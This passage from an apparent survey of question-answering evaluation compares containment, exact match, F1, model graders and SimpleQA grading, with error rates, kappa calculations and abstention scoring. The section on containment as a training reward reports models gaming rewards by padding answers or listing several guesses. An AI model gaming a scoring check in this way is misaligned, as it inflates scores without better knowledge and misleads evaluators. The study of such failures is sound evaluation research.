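Containment scored all four language models too low, by 14.5 to 17.0 points on Natural Questions and by 7.4 to 8.1 on TriviaQA. Over all five systems, it accepted wrong answers in only 1.1% of the Natural Questions results but rejected right answers in 14.7%. For these systems, the main fault of containment, like that of exact match, was rejecting right answers.

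Length alone did not produce false credit. ChatGPT's answers were about the same length with GPT-3.5 (42 tokens) and GPT-4 (40 tokens), but on Natural Questions, 4.0% of the GPT-3.5 answers that containment accepted were wrong, against 0.3% for GPT-4. Containment is much safer for scoring a chat model that states one answer and then adds background than a model that weighs several candidates in writing.

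Wang and colleagues sorted 100 errors for each system by cause. Of the 100 errors on GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions, 60 involved paraphrases and 12 involved synonyms. Another 12 involved answers that arranged the same information differently, such as "September 8, 2010" for "8 September 2010", and 10 involved answers that gave only part of the reference. The remaining six involved misleading answers that contained the reference.

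The mixed rule also changed the ranking of two systems on Natural Questions. DPR+FiD scored 1.3 points higher than ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 under lexical matching but 4.1 points lower with human judges. Although DPR+FiD faced the stricter rule, lexical matching lowered its score less than ChatGPT's, probably because DPR+FiD had trained on the benchmark and learned the usual form of its answers.

An answer's language can affect its score as much as its wording. *Toolformer* also used containment on MLQA, which supplies an English passage and asks about it in another language. GPT-3 scored 3.4% on the Spanish questions and 24.7% on an all-English version, mostly because it did not follow the instruction to answer in English. Even a correct answer in Spanish would rarely contain the English reference.

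More recent studies also find that containment misses right answers. *RENDER* (2026) compared scoring rules on questions about stored memories. In one condition, with 4,500 answers from nine models, accuracy was 38.5% under containment and 50.5% under a model grader.

Containment works best when the answers are short. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), a study of attacks on factual recall, checked 200 containment decisions by hand and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. It had instructed the models to give short, exact answers, and the wrong ones usually named something completely different, such as "Birmingham" instead of "York". Under these conditions, exact match would probably have worked almost as well.

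### What the reverse match adds

*Beyond Math and Code* tested how much its scores depended on matching in both directions. It compared three versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: the original, one trained with an earlier method, FSPO, and one trained with the paper's own method, CorVer. It then rescored the same answers to 35,821 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, this time requiring each answer to contain a reference answer.

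| Version | Accepted only by the reverse match | Either direction | One direction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 457 answers | 37.68 | 36.20 | −1.48 |
| FSPO | 432 answers | 40.60 | 39.36 | −1.24 |
| CorVer | 132 answers | 45.98 | 45.67 | −0.31 |

CorVer's lead over FSPO grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points. The original and FSPO versions gave more than three times as many answers that were only part of a reference as CorVer did, so they benefited more from the lenient rule. The paper's main results therefore slightly understate its method's advantage on these benchmarks, at least for this model.

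These figures don't show how many of the 457 answers deserved credit, because the reverse match accepts both "Darwin" and "November". On a sample of 300 questions, a model grader gave the three versions between 0.3 and 2.0 points more than the two-way rule did, so the rule was not too generous overall. The effect is small compared with the 14.6-point gap between GPT-3's two WebQuestions scores, but many papers report improvements of only one or two points.

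### Containment as a training reward

An evaluator uses a scoring rule once, after the model has finished training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers thousands of times during training, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. Training can therefore reinforce any method that raises the model's score without improving its knowledge. This matters especially for search agents, which are models that learn to query a search engine before they answer.

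Suppose a model gives Marcel Duchamp a 50% chance of being the right artist, Francis Picabia 30% and Fernand Léger 20%. The table gives the expected reward for naming one, two or all three.

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcel Duchamp | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marcel Duchamp, Francis Picabia | 0 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Marcel Duchamp, Francis Picabia, Fernand Léger | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

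Adding another guess to an answer can raise its score under containment but never lower it, whereas exact match marks the answer wrong. F1 can also reward an extra guess. If the two names are equally long and share no words, adding the second raises the expected F1 whenever its probability is more than half that of the first.

*MaskSearch* (2025) tried a reward based on token recall, a graded form of containment. The model learned to add large amounts of irrelevant text, and its real performance fell. When the reward also penalised long answers, the model listed several candidate answers within the limit. A reward from a model grader worked better, with gains of 34.71 and 19.48 over the other two rewards. But a model also graded the evaluation, and it may have favoured the version trained with a similar grader.

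Song and colleagues compared exact match, containment and F1 as rewards. Containment often led to long answers with irrelevant information, but F1 produced the longest responses overall. Both can be true because a response includes the reasoning and searches as well as the final answer. The researchers chose F1 as their reward and kept containment for evaluation.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a similar problem but attributes it to exact match. With that reward, the model wrote excessively long answers to raise its chances of including the right one, so the researchers switched to F1. Strict exact match gives zero to any answer with extra words, so it could not have caused this, and the reward was probably some form of containment. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines its exact-match reward for search agents strictly, so papers on the same kind of system seem to use "exact match" for two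 different rules.

Some longer answers contain one guess with extra detail rather than several guesses. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward that treats an answer of at least two words as equivalent to the same answer with one word added. After training with one version of this reward, 17.5% of the model's answers contained the reference plus other words, up from 2.0%. A typical case was "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates". A model grader accepted 95.6% of these longer answers and classed only 1.2% as hedged.

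Another version of the reward raised the average answer length from 2.6 to 5.5 words. Exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, while the share of answers the grader accepted barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%. The reward gave the model no reason to keep its answers short, so they grew longer without becoming less accurate. Containment would have been a better measure of this model than exact match, even though a similar tolerance for extra words in the reward caused the longer answers.

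*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) defends string matching as a reward. Its program checks whether the agent's written thoughts contain entities used to construct the question. The paper argues that this takes almost no compute and is harder to exploit than a model grader, which plausible-sounding text can mislead. That is a real advantage, but an agent could still list many names in its thoughts in the hope that some of them match.

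Some researchers use a different scoring rule at each stage. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used containment to select 4,500 worked examples for training, F1 as the reward in reinforcement learning, and exact match for its main results. Containment is less risky as a one-time filter than as a reward, because the model that writes the examples isn't being trained to pass it. It can still let through some long or hedged answers, which a model trained on them would imitate.

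## Model graders and answers that decline

A model grader judges an answer by its meaning, so it can accept a paraphrase and reject an answer that contains the right name but says that name is wrong. It can also recognise abstentions, so the evaluator can decide separately how to score "I don't know".

### Three kinds of grader

In 2022, Bulian and colleagues released BEM, a small model trained only to predict whether two answers to the same question are equivalent. Some of its training data came from SQuAD. BEM returns a score, and the evaluator chooses the threshold above which an answer counts as correct.

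An entailment model has a more general task, which is to estimate the probability that one text implies another. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) used an existing entailment model as a grader. The first text contained the question and the answer being graded, and the second contained the question and the reference. One example asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The reference is "yes", but the answer explained that both were American without using the word "yes". Containment would reject this answer, even though it implies the reference.

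Entailment models sometimes miss an answer stated word for word inside a long response, so Balamurali and Cheng combined theirs with containment. If s is the entailment probability and m is 1 when the answer contains the reference and 0 otherwise, then

z = w₁s + w₂m, and P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

They fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ on 5,000 HotpotQA questions and accepted an answer when P was above 0.5. (As printed, the formula has no constant term, so with positive weights P could never fall below 0.5. Anyone reimplementing it would need to add one.)

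The third kind of grader is a general language model with written instructions. Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024), in *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, published a typical prompt. It tells the model that it is an expert judge, supplies the question, the reference answers and the candidate answer, and asks for an explanation followed by "yes" or "no" on a new line. It also includes a few solved examples. The program collects three responses and takes the majority verdict. Here is one of their cases:

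| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Who lived in Jamestown before the arrival of the English? |
| Reference answer | Uninhabited |
| Candidate answer | Virginia Algonquians |
| First and second responses | The Virginia Algonquians lived in the area, so the answer is correct. Yes. |
| Third response | The reference says that Jamestown was uninhabited, so the answer is incorrect. No. |
| Verdict | Yes |

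The grader departed from the reference because its prompt included an instruction to use its own knowledge as well. Kamalloo and colleagues count this as a success, since the reference is inaccurate. But a grader with this instruction can also accept a wrong answer that matches an error in its own knowledge. This is a particular risk when the grader and the tested model come from the same family and share mistakes.

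Model graders ranked systems more as people did when they gave explanations and when several verdicts were put to a vote. Kamalloo and colleagues used model graders to rank 12 question-answering systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions, and compared the results with a ranking based on human judgement. With Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 81.6 out of 100 for a single verdict without an explanation and 93.0 for three verdicts with explanations. Nine verdicts raised it only to 93.8. Zephyr's scores for the systems differed from the human scores by 3.0 points on average, and GPT-4 Turbo's by 2.4. Another open grader, Mistral 7B, scored one system's zero-shot answers higher than its few-shot answers, while people scored the few-shot answers higher.

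### Agreement with people

Balamurali and Cheng compared several graders on the same 3,000 answers, which five models gave to questions from five datasets, including TriviaQA and a set of medical exam questions. Three people judged each answer, and the majority decided.

The paper's abstract says that entailment with containment matched GPT-4o at 89.9% accuracy. Its results table gives 84.5% for the combined method and 83.6% for GPT-4o. The table is probably the better guide, because its accuracy, F1 and correlation figures are consistent with one another. They also make it possible to work out the errors in each direction, shown here as percentages of all answers:

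| Grader | Agreement with people | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 56.2 | 26.7 | 17.1 | 63.2 |
| BEM | 82.3 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 83.6 | 12.9 | 3.5 | 63.5 |
| Entailment with containment | 84.5 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 63.7 |

People accepted 72.9% of the answers. BEM came closest to this rate, even though it agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-4o did, because it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. GPT-4o was stricter and would have scored the five models about 9 points too low on average.

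Whether the errors cancel depends on how many answers are right. If r is the share of right answers that a grader accepts, w the share of wrong answers it accepts, and c the true share of right answers, then

reported score = c × r + (1 − c) × w.

In this study, BEM accepted about 87% of correct answers (r) and 32% of wrong ones (w), while GPT-4o accepted about 82% and 13%. At the same rates, a model that got only 10% of a hard benchmark right would score about 37% with BEM and 20% with GPT-4o. Wrongly accepted answers inflate scores most on hard benchmarks, because more of the answers there are wrong.

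Error rates vary with the questions. The better graders agreed with people more than 90% of the time on SQuAD, the source of BEM's training data, but only 65% to 74% of the time on the medical questions. In the study, Llama and GPT-4o had to return a single digit with no explanation. Balamurali and Cheng blame this restriction for Llama's failure, which is consistent with the improvement that Kamalloo and colleagues got from explanations.

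Larger models also make odd grading mistakes. In *SMILE*, Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 225 answers to questions about text, images and videos. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged simple comparisons. It also accepted a wrong answer that included a table, apparently because the table made the answer look concrete.

Their alternative measures how similar a model's answer is in meaning to the reference, and also checks the answer for the reference's key words. It first rewrites a short reference as a full sentence, which is closer in style to a model's answer. For example, "8" becomes a statement about a conversion rate. The method agreed with human judgement at least as well as GPT-4o did and ran about nine times as fast. However, the sample was small, and the human judges were also authors of the paper.

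### Correcting agreement for chance

Llama's 56.2% agreement sounds like a weak grader that is right more often than not. But a program that accepted every answer would have agreed with people 72.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

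Chance agreement depends on how often each rater accepts an answer. Llama accepted 63.2% and people accepted 72.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 46.1% of the answers and both would reject 10.0%, so p_e is 56.1%. The observed agreement is almost the same, so kappa is 0.00. Llama's verdicts contained practically no information about which answers were right. The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.56 for BEM, 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for entailment with containment.

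Raw agreement overstates a grader's reliability most when the tested model is very good or very bad. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 95% of answers, and the grader and the people mark the same share of answers correct. If that share is 50%, kappa is 0.90. If it is 90%, kappa is 0.72, and if it is 95%, kappa is only 0.47. A grader with high raw agreement on a strong model's answers may therefore be poor at finding the few that are wrong.

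Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both figures for 21 graders, including some released in early 2026. Their graders chose the better of two answers, which is a different task from checking one answer against a reference. The closest of their three tests to factual grading is JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. These are some of the results:

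| Grader | Agreement on JudgeBench | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.28 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro led on raw agreement and Claude Opus 4.6 on kappa, but the choice of test affected rankings more than the choice of measure. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench. An evaluator should therefore check a grader on a sample of the answers it will grade.

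Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because it would have to be about 71%, which is implausible for a balanced mix of labels. The raw 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and disagreements over ties probably account for some of the difference.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. Two of Balamurali and Cheng's annotators agreed on 119 of 120 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet the correlation between their judgements was zero. Kappa is also zero if one person accepts every answer and the other rejects just one. Publishing the number of errors in each direction avoids this problem and lets readers compute either measure.

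### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA uses a prompted model to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The prompt explains these grades mostly through examples. The examples below come from the version of the prompt in SimpleQA Verified. They answer a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the reference answer is Malia and Sasha.

| Answer, shortened | Grade | Reason |
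|---|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct | It gives the right names despite the doubt. |
| Malia, Sasha, and Susan | Incorrect | The third name is wrong. |
| Malia | Incorrect | It gives one name as if it were the full answer. |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted | It leaves out a name and admits this. |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Not attempted | It doesn't settle on one pair. |

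Containment would give full credit to the last answer, which includes "Malia and Sasha", and reject the first if the reference were "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". The grader handles both sensibly. But the third and fourth answers contain the same correct information, and one is graded as wrong while the other, which admits doubt, is graded as an abstention. A small change in a model's style can therefore turn wrong answers into abstentions, or the reverse.

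Haas and colleagues looked for answers that were hard for the original SimpleQA grader to classify. They graded each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses on which the ten verdicts disagreed most and found four recurring patterns.

Some correct answers added information or corrected the question. When asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model named the right man but pointed out that he stayed until 1950. Other responses gave approximate numbers, such as 180 stars per hour when the reference was 200. In the remaining two patterns, it was unclear whether the model had answered at all. Some responses stated that the information didn't exist or was hard to find, and others politely avoided the question. For example, a model wrote at length that a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department for a very long time when asked how many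 years he had worked there.

Grading an answer repeatedly reveals where a grader's verdicts vary, but it misses mistakes that the grader makes every time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave highly repeatable verdicts when comparing two answers, yet its choices departed from an even split between the two answer positions by 19 percentage points. A grader that reads one answer at a time can't have this position bias, but it can make other errors just as consistently.

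### Ranges, hedges and false refusals

The original grader had to check that a number was correct to the last significant figure of the reference. Haas and colleagues removed this instruction and wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference. The reference for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 became 8,282, with anything from 8,199 to 8,365 accepted. A response of 8,333 therefore changed from incorrect to correct.

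The width of the range depends on the quantity. Small counts and exact values, which made up 44% of the numeric answers, still have to match exactly. Medium-sized quantities, generally from 51 to 10,000, allow a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, although the model's knowledge had not changed. The team made this comparison before removing some of the easiest questions.

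The ranges make grading more consistent, though some are generous. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 and accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model with only a rough figure of 2.1 million could pass by answering "2,100,000" instead of "about 2.1 million". Under the grading prompt, openly approximate answers such as "around 100k" count as not attempted when a question has a narrower range, so presenting a rough figure as exact can help.

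Under the new prompt, the grader looks for a final choice in a hedged answer. If the response mentions several candidates but settles on one, the grader judges that one. If it never settles, the grader marks it "not attempted". A list of guesses without a final choice therefore loses the advantage it has under containment, because it now scores no higher than declining to answer.

Model graders can also misjudge lists in other ways. The ReCoQA grader, for example, rejected some correct lists because their items came in a different order. Benchmark authors can reduce the difficulty by saying in the question how many items they expect. One question in a Korean benchmark modelled on SimpleQA asks for all three meanings of the white background in South Korea's flag.

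In *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) also object to how the original SimpleQA grading treats false refusals, which claim that no record of a fact exists when the fact is documented online. The original rules can class these as not attempted, the same grade as "I don't know", even though "no record exists" is a false factual statement. Ko and colleagues therefore told their grader to mark false refusals and vague responses as incorrect.

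SimpleQA Verified is more lenient. Its prompt lists an answer that begins "I cannot find any information" as an example of "not attempted". This makes some sense, since such an answer might only describe the limits of the model's memory. But two benchmarks from the same family can now grade nearly identical answers differently.

### How abstention changes a ranking

Exact match and containment give an abstention zero, the same mark as a wrong answer. SimpleQA's main score treats them differently. It combines accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, with the share answered correctly out of those attempted. If c is accuracy and a is the share attempted, the second figure is c/a. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

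F = 2c / (1 + a).

Papers often call this F1, but it has nothing to do with the word overlap that token F1 measures. Consider two models that each answer 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Model B scores 5 points higher on accuracy, but model A scores 8.3 points higher on the F-score. A's lead can shrink depending on how refusals are graded. If 20 of A's 50 abstentions were false refusals, the rule in *KoSimpleQA* would count them as wrong, and A's F-score would fall to 47.1.

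Similar reversals appear in the results that Haas and colleagues published for SimpleQA Verified:

| Model | Attempted | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 99.3 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4 | 17.3 | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 96.5 | 23.0 | 23.4 |

In each pair, the first model has the higher F-score and the lower accuracy. The differences in F-score are too small to mean much on 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 8.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4 in accuracy is large enough to be meaningful, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Flash knew more. Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions, and it would have matched Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by guessing correctly on about 13% of those it declined.

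These models are from 2024 and 2025, and scores have risen since. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered SimpleQA Verified with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has since released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the 72.1% figure shows progress only up to that date.

### The case for rewarding abstention

When answers are scored by accuracy, a model can gain a mark by guessing but never by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores, and most popular benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. A method that makes a model more cautious can therefore appear to make it worse.

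OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Scoring rules differ in how sure a model must be for a guess to raise its expected score. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p exceeds L / (1 + L).

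| Scoring rule | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, exact match or containment | 0% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | Half the model's current F-score |
| 1 point lost per wrong answer | 50% |
| 3 points lost per wrong answer | 75% |
| 9 points lost per wrong answer | 90% |

The F-score line follows from the formula above. Counted in questions, each extra guess adds 2p to the numerator of F and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F when p is greater than half of F. Model A, with an F-score of 53.3, would gain from any guess with more than a 26.7% chance of being right. The F-score therefore discourages guesses that are very unlikely to be right but still rewards many that are probably wrong.

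Some benchmarks penalize wrong answers more heavily. AA-Omniscience, part of the main index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, scores models from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. On such a scale, model A would get 30 and model B −10. Newer models seem to make few errors on AA-Omniscience. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that figure for an unreleased Google model and describes it as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Such a rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 45, its errors could be reported as 5% of all questions, 9% of those attempted or 10% of those not answered correctly.

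A penalty is unfair if the prompt doesn't mention it, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule there, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered both normally and with a simple safeguard, in which it generated two answers and declined if they disagreed.

Without a stated rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the prompt told the model never to decline and the safeguard chose the better of two answers. When wrong answers cost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

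The main difficulty is choosing the penalty. Kalai and colleagues note that how serious an error is depends on how the answer is used. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A benchmark can't represent every use with one number, but it can report results at several penalties. Any such score also depends on how well the grader recognises abstentions, and false refusals show that this is not always simple.

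### Epoch AI's instruction to guess

Epoch AI, which runs SimpleQA Verified on many models, took the opposite approach. On 27 August 2026, it began adding an instruction to every question and retired all its earlier scores, which were measured without it. The instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." It then tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and asks for a single best guess.

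The change came on the recommendation of Generality Labs, which helped to develop and test the wording. Epoch AI tried nine instructions, as well as the question alone, on all 1,000 questions with a set of 12 models. With the bare question, the rates of declining were very uneven:

| Model | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% |

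Across the models that Epoch AI re-evaluated, the average rate of declined answers fell from 15% to under 1% with the instruction. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, which it finds easier to interpret than the F-score. Without the instruction, declining limited Claude Haiku 4.5 to an accuracy of at most 18% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to at most 36%, however much they knew.

With the instruction, the choice between accuracy and the F-score hardly matters. When a model attempts every question, its F-score equals its accuracy. When it attempts 99% of them, an accuracy of 50% gives an F-score of 50.3%.

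A model's score on the bare question reflects both its knowledge and its willingness to answer. The score helps predict how the model will behave when someone asks it a factual question without further guidance. But low accuracy could mean that the model knows little or that its developer trained it to be cautious. The F-score reduces the penalty for caution but doesn't separate these two explanations.

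Instructing the model to guess makes accuracy a closer measure of what it can recall. The score then includes half-remembered facts that a cautious model would otherwise withhold, along with a few lucky guesses. Lucky guesses should be rare on SimpleQA Verified, where most answers are specific names, dates and numbers, though the wider numeric ranges make them slightly more likely. Measuring recall suits Epoch AI, which also uses the scores in a general index of model capabilities. The scores give almost no indication of how often the model would invent an answer in ordinary use, because it was told to guess.

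Epoch AI's instruction is in effect an open rubric with a penalty of zero. To measure both recall and caution, an evaluator could run the benchmark a second time with a stated penalty, such as 3 points for each wrong answer. The first run would show how many questions the model can answer correctly when wrong answers carry no penalty, and the second would show whether it can identify which answers to withhold.

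## The same answers under five scoring rules: a zero-shot and few-shot comparison

A scoring rule's errors matter most when they affect one side of a comparison more than the other. Comparisons between zero-shot and few-shot answers are especially prone to this problem because zero-shot answers tend to be longer. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) used five rules to score one model's answers to the same questions with and without demonstrations. Demonstrations nearly tripled the score under exact match, lowered it under two automatic graders, and raised it slightly according to human judges.

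### How the test worked

The team drew 301 questions at random from the open version of Natural Questions and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten of these search Wikipedia and produce a short answer from the passages they find. The other two are both InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), an instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3, which answered closed-book with two different prompts. One prompt had no examples, and the other had 64 question-answer pairs drawn at random from the benchmark's training set.

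Many systems gave identical answers, so the 3,612 outputs came to 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the authors judged every pair without seeing the reference answer or the system's name, and they could search the web for evidence. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), mostly because the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that changes over time. A third annotator settled these cases. The team then added the accepted answers to the reference lists and rescored all the systems.

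Judging without a reference is more lenient than the usual method, because the judges could accept answers based on a reading of the question that the benchmark did not cover. The judging was also not fully blind in practice, because the length of a zero-shot answer could reveal its source.

### Five results for one model

In this table, BEM is the small model trained to recognise equivalent answers. The prompted grader is InstructGPT itself, and it received the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, followed by "Is candidate correct?"

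| Scoring rule | Zero-shot | 64 demonstrations | Difference | Rank among 12 systems, zero-shot / few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6 | 33.9 | +21.3 | 12 / 11 |
| Token F1 | 27.5 | 50.5 | +23.0 | 12 / 11 |
| BEM | 63.5 | 59.5 | −4.0 | 4 / 9 |
| Prompted grader | 77.1 | 67.8 | −9.3 | 1 / 5 |
| People | 71.4 | 75.8 | +4.4 | 4 / 1 |

The answers are the same in every row, but the measured effect of the demonstrations ranges from +23.0 to −9.3 points. The scoring rule also changes how the model ranks against other systems. With demonstrations, InstructGPT is second from last under exact match and first when people judge the answers.

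Token F1 gives partial credit, which adds 14.9 points to the zero-shot score and 16.6 to the few-shot score, so the gap between them widens slightly.

Human graders marked 228 of 301 answers correct with the few-shot prompt and 215 with the zero-shot prompt. Chance could produce a 13-question gap in such a small sample, so the test is only weak evidence that demonstrations helped the model answer correctly.

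### How much of the gain was format

Measured values can now go into the formula score = 100 × c × f. The value of c comes from human judgement, and f is the exact-match score divided by 100 × c.

| | Zero-shot | 64 demonstrations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people (c) | 71.4% | 75.8% | 1.06 |
| Share of those accepted by exact match (f) | 18% | 45% | 2.53 |
| Exact-match score | 12.6 | 33.9 | 2.69 |

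If exact match had accepted the zero-shot answers at the few-shot rate, the zero-shot score would have been 31.9. Format therefore accounts for 19.3 of the 21.3 points, and the remaining 2.0 come from additional correct answers. If we change c before f, correctness accounts for 0.8 points. By either calculation, more than 90% of the gain under exact match came from the form of the answers.

This supports a similar explanation for GPT-3's gains on Natural Questions but doesn't prove it, because GPT-3 was a base model and may have failed in other ways without demonstrations.

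Even after 64 demonstrations, exact match rejected 55% of the answers that people accepted. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, reports the same problem. Gopher's score on Natural Questions rose from 10.1% to 28.2% with 64 demonstrations, but the model still tended to add extra information, and many of its correct answers earned no credit.

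Kamalloo and colleagues did not report results for a third prompt, a zero-shot one that asked only for a short answer. Such a prompt would have made the test more informative, because it might have removed much of the exact-match gap.

### Why the graders put the zero-shot answers ahead

People rejected 86 of the zero-shot answers. The researchers read these and classed 47 as unattributable, meaning they could find no support for what the answer stated. The prompted grader had accepted 30 of the 47 and BEM 18. GPT-4, which the researchers tested as a grader in an appendix, had accepted 9.

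These mistakes are enough to explain the reversal. Marking the 30 answers wrong would lower the prompted grader's zero-shot score from 77.1% to 67.1%, just below its few-shot score of 67.8%. The same correction would lower BEM's zero-shot score to 57.5%, two points below its few-shot score. GPT-4 scored both prompts at 68.8%, and the correction would lower its zero-shot score to 65.8%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the zero-shot prompt, because the graders probably also accepted some wrong few-shot answers, which the paper does not count.

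Long answers create this risk because they add details to a name or date, and some of those details may be fabricated. When asked who Rose is in the second season of *The Fall*, InstructGPT described a mysterious woman connected to supernatural events in the town. The researchers found that the whole description was fabricated. GPT-4 did not judge the answer and responded with a request for more context.

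Another of their examples is less clear. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson. The researchers count this as wrong because Nicholson won in 1976. But the 1976 ceremony honoured films from 1975, so a different judge could reasonably have accepted the answer.

The prompted grader was also too strict with the short few-shot answers, accepting 24 fewer than people did, but it accepted 17 more zero-shot answers than they did. This may be because a bare phrase that differs from the reference gives less information about how it answers the question than a full sentence does.

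InstructGPT was grading its own answers, but bias towards them is unlikely to be the main cause of the zero-shot lead, because BEM also scored the zero-shot answers higher, and InstructGPT marked down its own few-shot answers. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested for self-preference directly, using several open models as both answerers and graders, and found none.

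The wording of the grading prompt probably had more influence. Wang and colleagues also had text-davinci-003 grade its own zero-shot answers to Natural Questions. It scored 58.8% by its own grading and 65.5% by human grading. (Another table in their paper gives the human-graded score as 70.3%, which would widen the gap.) The grader was therefore too harsh by at least 6.7 points, whereas in the 2023 test it was too generous by 5.7. Wang and colleagues had told it to judge "according to the question and golden answers", while the shorter prompt asked only whether the candidate was correct, which left the grader more room to rely on what it had learned in training. The human judges also used different standards, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

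### Agreement on the ranking of 12 systems

The researchers measured how well each rule reproduced the human ranking with Kendall's τ. Twelve systems form 66 pairs. If a rule puts C pairs in the same order as people and D pairs in the opposite order, then, apart from an adjustment for ties,

τ = (C − D) / 66.

A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column below leaves out both InstructGPT entries and is calculated from the published accuracies.

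| Scoring rule | τ, all 12 systems | τ, ten retrieval systems |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| BEM | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Prompted grader | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Exact match put 39 pairs in the same order as people did and 24 in the opposite order, with three ties. Of the 24 reversals, 17 involved InstructGPT. Exact match was a usable if imperfect guide to the ranking among the retrieval systems, which all give short answers in a similar style, but it failed when the comparison included a model that wrote differently.

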